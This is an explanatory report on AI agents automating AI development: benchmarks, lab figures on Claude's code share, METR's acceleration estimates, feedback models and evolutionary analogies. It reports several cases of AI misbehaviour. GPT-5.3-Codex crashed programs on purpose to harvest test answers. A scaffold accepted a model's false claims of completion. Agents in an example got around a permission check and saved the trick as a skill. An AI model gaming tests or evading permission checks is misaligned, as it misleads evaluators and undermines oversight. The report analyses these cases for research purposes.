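| Pre-training: train a language model from scratch | 12 hours, 4 GPUs | OLMo 2 recipe | Perplexity 14.17 (lower is better) | 12.77 | 1.11 |
| Mid-training: prepare a model for a fixed reinforcement-learning stage | 12 hours, 4 GPUs | PRISM data mixture | Accuracy 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 |
| Post-training: train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | 12 hours, 4 GPUs | Miles | 0.539 of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.99 |
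| Inference: write the software that runs a 320-billion-parameter model | 12 hours, 4 GPUs | SGLang | $8.18 per GPU-hour in simulated income | $11.52 | 1.41 |
| Harness: write a coding agent's scaffold | 6 hours, 1 GPU | Claude Code | Task score 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 |
| Cluster management: share GPUs among 28 models | 4 hours, 16 GPUs | Nvidia Dynamo | Service score 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 |

The GPUs are Nvidia GB300s. Opus 5.5 beat the baseline on five tasks and came within 0.006 of it on post-training, where each solved 18 test problems that the other missed, so their results on that task are statistically indistinguishable.

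The benchmark's summary figure, the Singularity-Index, is the average of the six ratios. Pre-training is an example of how one ratio arises. The agent receives eight million web documents and chooses the model's size, layout and training method. Its finished model then predicts the text of 4,007 documents that it has never seen. Opus 5.5's model had a perplexity of 12.77 and the baseline's had 14.171. Lower is better, so the baseline's figure goes on top:

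14.171 / 12.77 = 1.110

For the other tasks, where higher is better, the agent's score goes on top. The index is then

(1.110 + 1.823 + 0.989 + 1.408 + 1.070 + 1.109) / 6 = 1.251

A failed task adds zero to the sum and a ratio has no upper limit, so one very large win can raise the index a great deal. If Opus 5.5 had only matched the baseline on mid-training, its index would have been 1.11.

Opus 5.5 won the pre-training task with about half the baseline's training computation. It first measured how fast the GPUs could process text, and used the result to choose a smaller model. It also used a newer optimiser, Muon, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of training. The baseline was the better of two published OLMo configurations that Zhou and colleagues tried, so it was less closely fitted to the task. The comparison is a fair test of whether an agent can replace existing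 work, but not of how well engineers would have done if they had spent the same 12 hours trying to lower the same score.

Much of Opus 5.5's large mid-training win came from answer format, as in the Hyperagents experiments. The fixed reinforcement-learning stage that follows mostly teaches the model to give its answers in the right format. Opus 5.5 had already trained its model to do this and to finish its reasoning within the length limit. The model's gains came from mathematics and programming questions. On graduate-level science questions, no agent's model did clearly better than guessing.

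Of the six tasks, the harness task comes closest to self-redesign, because Opus 5.5 wrote an alternative to Claude Code, the scaffold it was running in. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Code as the baseline and tested both scaffolds with three other models. They didn't then move Opus 5.5 into the new scaffold. The new scaffold scored only 0.031 higher than Claude Code, and it led because it repaired one more bug, which is worth 0.067 because the score averages 15 results. The new scaffold did worse than Claude Code on the other kind of work, writing fast GPU code.

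The other ten agents averaged 0.60. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.968 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.802, while no agent built on an open model exceeded 0.70. Failed submissions explain some of the low scores. Eight of the 66 submissions scored zero, six of them on inference.

Each agent made one scored attempt at each task. Zhou and colleagues later reran the inference task with Opus 5.5 at four lower levels of reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 beat SGLang at two of them and fell short at the other two, earning $7.31 per GPU-hour at "high" effort but $11.07 at "medium". These runs aren't exact repeats, but their results vary enough that a second attempt might not reproduce the "all six" result. The lower-effort runs also ended early, after 3.8 to 10.9 hours, although the instructions were to use all 12.

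### What other benchmarks let agents change

These three benchmarks belong to a larger group, whose members differ mainly in how much the agent can change. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is at the narrow end and lets the agent change little more than the training data. PostTrainBench covers all of post-training, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch covers a single training script, and RE-Bench covers a range of research-engineering work.

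| Benchmark | What the agent may change | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RSIBench-Data | Training data and a few permitted settings; the base model, optimiser and evaluation stay fixed | Other agents, and the model before training |
| PostTrainBench | Data, starting point, objective and settings for post-training a base model | The developer's own instruction-tuned model |
| autoresearch | Anything in one training script | Classical search methods, in a separate study |
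| RE-Bench | Its own solution to each research-engineering task, including core components | Human experts |

A narrow benchmark makes it easier to tell where a gain came from. If agents can change only the data, a better model must result from better data or chance. A wide benchmark gives agents room for larger improvements, but someone then has to read the code to find out what caused them. The classification in *AI4AI-Bench* attempts to identify these causes.

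Meng and colleagues also recorded how agents used feedback over repeated attempts. Each agent had 16 hours and $500 of training time to improve a separate 35-billion-parameter model. In 14 of the 24 combinations of agent and task, a later attempt scored higher than the first valid one. But when an agent carried on after its best result, its last attempt scored lower in 78% of cases and equalled the best in the rest. The extra work had stopped producing improvements, though the agent could still submit its best attempt.

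### Why the June and November results differ

In a June study, agents rarely matched human-built baselines. In another study five months later, one agent matched or beat such baselines on all six tasks. The difference between these results is not a measure of five months' progress, because the studies have no models in common and differ in almost everything else.

The models themselves improved. The best evidence is a comparison within Singularity-Bench, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.251 with the same scaffold, tasks and budgets. Nearly half of that difference comes from inference, where Opus 5's software earned $1.47 per GPU-hour. Opus 5.5's inference results varied enough that the true difference between the models could be much smaller or larger.

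**The tasks** also changed. In June every task was to write a scaffold around a fixed and fairly weak model, which limits how much any scaffold can achieve. In November only one of the six tasks was like this, and one of 11 agents beat the baseline on it, through a single bug. In June's two most similar domains, software repair and the command line, two of 18 combinations beat the baseline. Those rates are about the same, though the numbers are small and Claude Code may be a harder baseline to beat. The clearest wins in November came in pre-training, mid-training and inference, which the June study didn't cover.

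The baselines aren't equivalent. A scaffold such as Terminus-2 was built for the kind of task Lu and colleagues tested it on. The OLMo 2 recipe and the PRISM data mixture are general methods that their designers didn't tune for a budget of 12 hours on four GPUs, so an agent has more to gain by fitting its design to that budget. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about the same model. On average, Claude Opus 5 comfortably beat the original algorithms in August but fell short of the human baselines in November.

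The budgets differ more in hardware than in time. Builders in June had 12 or 24 hours, and in three domains their programs ran on a single older GPU. Agents in November had 4 to 12 hours but up to 16 much faster GPUs. Lu and colleagues also averaged three runs, while the November results come from one. The number of runs matters when scores are close to the baseline. In June's science domain, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.616, 0.520 and 0.581 against a baseline of 0.597, so a single run could have scored above or below it.

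The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 used the same tasks and budgets, so agents had probably become better at building AI systems by November. The size of the improvement since June is unknown. To measure it, researchers could run the June models on the November tasks, or the November models on the June tasks, several times each.

### From building parts to building a successor

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills needed for a system to improve every stage of its own development. The argument from "it can build each part" to "it could build its successor" needs at least five premises:

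1. The agent can build every necessary part at least as well as existing human work.
2. It can do so at the scale of a leading model.
3. The parts it builds work together.
4. It can supply the objectives and tests that people supplied in the benchmarks.
5. Known methods are enough, or the agent can invent what is missing.

The November results support the claim about parts only for one agent on six stages, with one attempt at each. Those stages don't cover the whole job, because agents received text that was already collected and converted into tokens, and their 655 practice tasks for reinforcement learning came with automatic checks. Nobody tested whether agents could obtain new data, write those checks, or judge whether the finished system was safe to release.

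Zhou and colleagues acknowledge scale as a limitation. The model that Opus 5.5 pre-trained has about 1.1 billion parameters and could not do Opus 5.5's job, just as the model in Conitzer's trial could not replace the AI that built it. Small tasks also suit agents, which can try a change and see the result within minutes. When one training run occupies a data centre for weeks, far fewer trials are possible and a mistake wastes much more time and computing power. Human teams face the same problem and also rely on small trials to plan large runs, so the gap in scale makes the conclusion less certain but does not refute it. Evidence from full-scale work has to come from the laboratories' own figures.

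The premise that the parts work together has hardly been tested. Each of the six tasks starts with components that other people made. The agent doesn't mid-train the model it pre-trained, and its inference software runs a model from another company. Results from the harness task suggest that combining parts could be difficult. The scaffold that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote scored 0.435 with one model inside it and 0.072 with another, mainly because it accepted the second model's false claims to have finished. Errors can also accumulate along a chain. If each of six stages had an independent 90% chance of working with the others, all six would work about 53% of the time. However, an agent that controls the whole chain can change one stage to suit the next, which the separate tasks didn't allow.

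People chose every objective in these benchmarks. Unless people kept doing so, an agent that builds a successor would need to decide what "better" means and how to test for it. There is reason to doubt that present agents would do this reliably. During development of the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues observed GPT-5.3-Codex writing programs that crashed on purpose and exposed the correct answers in their error messages. The agent collected all 591 answers from the development set this way. This didn't help on the hidden test, which the researchers had kept out of its reach. An agent in charge of its successor's tests could see the answers unless someone else prevented it.

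It is harder to tell whether agents invent methods or recall them. The agents in Singularity-Bench had no internet access, but their models had presumably learned from public papers and code, which may include some of the baselines. All ten agents that produced a pre-trained model chose an ordinary transformer in which every parameter is active for every word, although the rules let them divide the network into specialised sections. Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences between those models mainly to how much computation each agent got out of its GPUs, not to architecture. The majority voting in June and the imitation learning in August were also known methods, and AI-proposed network architectures mostly recombine existing ideas.

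An agent that relies on known methods may still be able to build a successor. Human engineers also build most new models from known methods, and a successor only needs to be better than the system that made it. If scale and careful engineering are enough for that, the agent doesn't have to invent anything. Invention matters more for whether improvement could continue over many generations, since the gains from a fixed set of methods would eventually run out.

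Researchers could directly test whether an agent can join the parts into a complete system, even at small scale. One agent would pre-train a model, take the same model through mid-training and post-training, write its inference software and scaffold, and submit the complete system. A team of engineers would do the same with an equal budget, and both systems would then attempt tasks that neither side had seen. To test the recursive claim as well, each finished system would have to build the next one. A system built on a billion-parameter model would almost certainly fail at this, so this second step needs far more computation than any of the three benchmarks used.

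## Measuring how much AI development AI does

When laboratories report how much AI contributes to the development of their leading models, the system in question is the whole development organisation, including its people. The figures that they publish measure three different quantities:

- **Share** is the fraction of the development work that AI does, in whatever unit someone counts the work.
- **Autonomy** is how far AI does a piece of work without people setting the goal, choosing the method or stepping in.
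- **Speed-up** is the pace of development with AI divided by the pace the same laboratory would have without it.

Suppose engineers used to write 100 small programs a month, and an AI now writes 80 of them from detailed instructions. Its share is 80%, but its autonomy is low. If the instructions for each program take as long to write as the program did, the AI doesn't speed up the work.

### How much of the code Claude writes

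In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. Anthropic calculates it by dividing the merged lines it can trace to Claude by all merged lines. It considers the result conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. Its leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when including scripts and experimental code.

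The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that meant a rise from 100 lines to 800, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the engineer would still have written 160 lines, more than the old total. An 80% share therefore doesn't establish that people write less code than before, although one employee reported having written none for about five months.

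Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have taken four years to do it. Without Claude, Anthropic would have left the errors alone, so the fixes didn't put it four years ahead of schedule.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks it still implies a large gain (Kwa, 2026). His argument depends on how much other work limits coding. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs fixed amounts of coding and of other work. If coding took no time at all, they could finish twice as many projects and would produce twice as much code, not eight times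 as much. An eightfold rise therefore means that either researchers can replace some of their other work with code that is now easy to produce, or much of the new code adds little to the research.

Kwa assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones, which rules out the second explanation. Under this assumption, all his models predict that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The assumption about quality is the weak one, because people have reason to ask for lines that are worth very little when code takes almost no effort to produce.

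### How much AI does on its own

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades work by how automated it is, so it captures both AI's share of the work and its autonomy. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model might apply the word "leads" more generously than the supervisor would, so the 26% would be more credible if the people involved had also rated a sample. The rise since February is better evidence than the 26% itself, provided the same model and instructions produced both figures.

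In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Because the definition describes what the system can do rather than how much of OpenAI's research it does, it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%. The definition also allows for considerable human help. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

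Deciding what to try next is the step that people have mostly kept for themselves. Anthropic tested Claude on this using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. A model was given the work up to that point and proposed the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, won 64%.

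But Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If, say, one in ten of a researcher's decisions leaves room for improvement, a model with these success rates would make the better choice in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24% of all decisions. It would be worth consulting but a poor replacement for the researcher.

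### Why share is not speed

Suppose AI takes over a fraction p of the working time that a project needs and does that part k times as fast. If nothing else changes, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computer programs that can run only partly in parallel. If 26% of the working time were eliminated, the project would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If 80% were eliminated, it would go five times as fast.

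| Share of working time that AI takes over | AI is 4 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 3.48 | 6.90 | 20.00 |

Neither of Anthropic's percentages can be used as p, because neither is a share of time. The 80% is a share of lines of code, and writing code is only part of the job. The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, and that work still takes time and supervision.

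The formula also assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. A ten-hour job might consist of four hours writing code, one reviewing it, three waiting for experiments and two deciding what to do. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the job takes 6.5 hours and the speed-up is 1.54. If the AI's code also takes twice as long to review, the job takes 7.5 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.33. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the three hours of waiting for experiments would limit the speed-up to 3.3.

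At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This may relieve the human reviewers, but another part of the work will then limit the speed of development.

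### How much faster staff think they are

Asking staff how much AI speeds them up seems to avoid these calculations. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated an average gain of around 12 times in informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was about double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

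Surveys outside Anthropic produce much smaller numbers. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about the speed of their work and the value of what they produced, because people who finish tasks twice as fast may spend the saved time on less valuable work. The 349 respondents reported a median gain in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and METR's *Featured Research* summary gives reasons to doubt even that.

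METR has also measured developers directly by comparing tasks done with and without AI. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later study, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, making them 1.22 times as fast, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both of the later confidence intervals include no effect. But METR (2026) suspects that the true speed-up is higher, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were disproportionately missing from the experiment. These trials don't refute the estimates from Anthropic's staff, who had newer tools in October, but they show that it is risky to accept such estimates without a measurement.

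METR had already criticised Anthropic's survey evidence in May 2026, when the company was using it to support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because of what staff had said about its limits. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

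METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own evaluations. It also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research long before it can do all of the work. METR examined that possibility at Anthropic later in the year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and the company's own analyses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a central judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the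 true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The most important public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the AECI before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Such an index also has no natural unit. If a point near the top of the scale represents less real progress than a point near the bottom, a doubling in points per year overstates the acceleration.

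Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other reasons for caution from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

METR's estimate of the acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models that outsiders can't test. It is higher than the 1.7 times given in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He also notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated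 an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. That is compatible with METR's estimate, since "at least 1.5" allows for 2 and METR doesn't exclude 1.5.

Anthropic started the process and invited METR to take part. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his.

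But METR couldn't publish all the evidence behind those conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

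Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the questions where the public data are weakest. There is some evidence that METR didn't simply adopt Anthropic's view. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

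METR measured an acceleration, which compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace. A speed-up compares the present pace with what it would be today without AI. The two differ if anything else has changed, such as the number of researchers or their computing power, or if AI was already helping before October 2025.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without that contribution would be 1.2. AI would therefore be making development 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. So even if METR's central figures are right, AI has not by itself doubled Anthropic's pace. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

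METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause. According to Infobae, it considered the 12-fold gains in the Slack polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's attribution neglects another kind of computing power. Research and development (R&D) compute runs the experiments that test researchers' ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

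software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work that AI does. If AI doubles the labour and Anthropic also doubles its R&D compute, progress becomes twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, progress would be only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast, so AI's labour would account for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic is below 50%, and he holds that this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

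An incentive to buy computing power is weaker evidence than a record of how much Anthropic bought. And if the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it worth having, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Tadepalli's figure is a better estimate of how much faster Anthropic would be with AI but no extra R&D compute, while the larger figure is closer to how much slower it would be if it had never used AI.

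Greenblatt's formula also helps reconcile the staff polls with METR's estimate. If AI quadrupled research labour, as the median respondent estimated in March, and R&D compute stayed the same, progress would be 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. A 12-fold gain, as in the October poll, would make it 3.9 times as fast, well above the top of METR's range. If the company's progress has doubled in speed, the March answers could therefore be roughly right, but either the October answers would have to be too high or some other bottleneck would have to be slowing progress.

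### When acceleration sustains itself

METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, though it isn't confident in that finding. But progress could continue even if the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to keep accelerating it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists, two of them at METR, examines how strong the feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself. It breaks the feedback into separate effects, such as that of better models on the rate at which researchers improve algorithms, and combines their strengths. It avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people apply it to any feedback, to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and to fully autonomous development.

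Economists express such strengths as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The paper's condition is that the combined feedback must exceed one. Roughly, a 1% improvement in AI has to lead, through the research it makes possible, to a further improvement of more than 1%. In their note on the paper, the two METR economists call its numerical estimates very loose. The effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the least certain, and they can't rule out either an acceleration that fades or one that is long and rapid.

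Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold and spells out what happens on each side of it. In his model, research capability x rises as the cost of a fixed set of research tasks falls. Its rate of growth is

dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is baseline research productivity, which more staff or computers would raise. The function f(x) falls as the remaining problems get harder, and e^Φ is the boost that research gets from AI. The value of Φ depends on capability one development cycle earlier, because an improvement can help only after it has become part of a finished successor. Three quantities then determine whether the feedback amplifies itself:

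- The **gain**, a, is how much a small rise in capability would increase research productivity if the laboratory could use all of it.
- The **closure**, χ, is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, review and integration into the successor.
- The **hardening**, σ, is how much the same rise in capability reduces the productivity of further research, because the easier problems are gone.

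Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

A small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1. Suppose an improvement could make research 15% more productive, but only 60% of that gain survives the development process, which leaves 9%. If the remaining problems have become 12% harder, R = 9/12 = 0.75. If the laboratory then speeds up its reviews and tests so that 90% of the gain survives, the boost is 13.5% and R = 13.5/12 ≈ 1.13, although the AI is no more capable or autonomous than before. Closure can be high even with extensive human involvement, as Burtsev points out, and it can be low for a highly autonomous AI if most of its work fails evaluation.

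The pace at which a laboratory improves its models is therefore a poor guide to whether R exceeds 1. Raising r speeds up development but leaves R unchanged, so a laboratory could double its pace with more staff and computers and still be below the threshold. A laboratory can also be above the threshold without anyone noticing. When research is fast relative to the development cycle, each cycle multiplies an extra improvement by about R. With R at 1.13 and a six-month cycle, that improvement would take almost three years to double. Even if METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is right, it doesn't establish whether Anthropic's R exceeds 1.

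Self-amplification can also end. In one version of the model, the hardening, σ = 2/(1 − x), increases as research approaches a frontier at x = 1. If the realised gain, χa, stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and self-amplification ends when R falls to 1, a third of the way to the frontier. A new scientific idea could move the frontier and restart the process.

Even measuring a whole laboratory may be too narrow to show whether AI development is self-sustaining. Two similar laboratories could each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither would amplify its improvements alone, but together they would have an R of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The more laboratories learn from each other, the less assessing a single company can show about AI development as a whole.

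### The data that laboratories don't report

The models need data that hardly anyone outside the laboratories has. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by leading laboratories or hardware vendors on how much of the work is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in AI models trace back to ideas that AI generated. Data on the first would make shares comparable between companies, and data on the second would help to test Tadepalli's objection. The third bears on autonomy, and Sarma and colleagues note that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

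Regular reports could include the hours people spend on each stage of development, the fraction of AI contributions that survive review, and the time from an improvement to its use in the next model. With those figures, outsiders could begin to estimate closure and cycle length. Gain is harder to observe because models, staff and computing power all change together, just as designs and improvers change together in an ordinary run of a self-improving agent.

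A laboratory could separate them with its own version of the swap test. It would give matched research teams the same problems and R&D compute, but an older model to some and a newer one to others, and compare how far each team gets. Staff might resist working without AI, but would probably object less to using last year's model. Repeating the comparison with each new model, on fresh problems of similar difficulty, would show whether successive models add more or less to research productivity.

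## The comparison with biological evolution

So far every comparison has set one AI system, or one laboratory, against another. A more ambitious comparison sets self-redesigning machines against life. The AI researcher Luc Steels, in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". A claim that machines evolve faster than organisms depends on an argument like this:

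1. Both processes vary, inherit and select.
2. Both can change how their own variation arises.
3. One scale can measure the change that each produces.
4. We can therefore say how much faster, or how much further, machines go.

### What the two processes share

A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ, if offspring resemble their parents, and if some of the differences affect how many offspring survive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* finds the same three elements in self-improving AI. Candidate updates supply the variation, evaluation selects among them, and stored files or weights carry the chosen ones forward. The paper gives the example of two coding agents that both get around a permission check. One keeps no record of the trick, so the trick can't spread by inheritance. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it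 again, and a model trained on that agent's work may pick up the habit too.

The table sets bacteria in a laboratory flask beside the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that keeps an archive of its versions.

| | Bacteria | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The DNA sequence | The agent's code |
| Where new variants come from | Mostly copying errors, which arise whether or not they help | A model's plan for fixing a failure in the parent's log |
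| What offspring inherit | A copy of the genome | A copy of the parent's code |
| What selects | Faster growth leaves more descendants | A rule that favours high scores when it picks parents |
| What people decide | Food, temperature and flask | Benchmark, scoring and selection rule |

Biological evolution and AI self-redesign differ most in where new variants come from. A bacterium's need for a mutation does not make that mutation more likely, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's planning model reads about a failure and proposes a remedy. An article in Stuff describes the idea that a language model might go further by predicting which functions it needs to survive and copy itself, then finding code that provides them. The article likens this to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria take up genes from their neighbours.

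Current systems have poor foresight, though. Nearly half of the agents the Darwin Gödel Machine generated on SWE-bench could no longer edit code. The planning model improves the odds that a variant will help, but testing still has to remove many bad ones.

The designers' choice of tests is a more serious difference. A coding agent's "fitness" is its score on tasks that people picked because they wanted better programmers, whereas organisms growing in a flask need no one to score them. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection. But they argue that a process becomes less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it, and they prefer to call AI development today domestication.

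The premise about shared process therefore holds only under a definition broad enough to cover dog breeding and much of engineering. Anyone applying findings about wild populations to AI systems, such as how fast populations change or how often selfish traits arise, would still need to check that the conditions match.

### Who does the redesigning

Evolution also seems to lack anything that redesigns itself. A bacterium doesn't find a gene that works badly and rewrite it. The lineage changes rather than the individual organism, so a biologist can see the change only by comparing descendants with ancestors.

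This objection is weaker than it seems, because the Darwin Gödel Machine also changes its lineage rather than the individual, since a parent edits only a copy of itself. Unlike a bacterium, however, the parent writes its child's code for a purpose.

Some evolving programs fall between the two. The computer scientist Lee Spector coined the term "autoconstructive evolution" for systems in which the evolving programs construct their own offspring. An ordinary genetic algorithm instead uses a fixed outside routine to copy, mutate and recombine programs. In Tierra and Avida, two simulated worlds of self-copying programs, each program reserves memory and copies its own instructions into it one at a time. Most programs make exact copies, and changes come from random mutation. Spector's PushGP gives programs more control. When a program finishes running, the code left on one of its stacks (a list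 that the program adds to and removes from at one end) becomes its offspring. A program can thus contain its own method for producing variants, and its offspring can inherit that method, which can itself evolve. Preliminary evidence suggests that the way programs make offspring changes substantially during a run.

Biological evolution is always autoconstructive in this sense, because organisms build their offspring with copying and repair enzymes that their own genes encode, and these enzymes evolve too. DGM-Hyperagents is also autoconstructive, since its improver is part of the program it edits. Biological evolution, however, never involves choosing a change for its likely effect.

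Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, argue that evolution changes all three of its own mechanisms:

- **Variation.** The way an embryo develops determines which new body forms a mutation can produce, and development itself evolves.
- **Selection.** Species alter their surroundings and one another, which changes the pressures on their descendants.
- **Inheritance.** New ways of reproducing can change what counts as an individual. A giraffe grows from a single cell, so its cells share nearly all their genes and have little to gain by competing. Selection then acts mainly on whole giraffes.

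By this account, evolution has greater depth than any of the five systems compared earlier, none of which could change its tests. But Watson and colleagues distinguish changing the process from improving it, which matches the earlier distinction between self-modification and self-improvement. They argue that unless something selects for long-run success, a change in how variation arises seems as likely to hinder later adaptation as to help it.

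### What evolvability is

Biologists call this property evolvability. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, trace the word to the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who in 1931 listed it among the characteristics of living things. Of the 47 uses they found from the 1970s, only eight concerned life or its chemical forerunners. Nearly all the rest were about machine learning, so both fields have long used the word.

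Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg gave the concept much of its modern form in 1996, and Crother and Murray summarise their definition as the ability to generate variation. Producing many mutants is not enough, because selection has nothing to act on if they all die. Suppose an animal would run faster with longer legs. If one gene scales all four legs together, a single mutation can lengthen them all. If each leg has its own gene, most mutations produce a limp, and an improvement needs four matching mutations at once. The first animal is more evolvable, although both may run equally well today.

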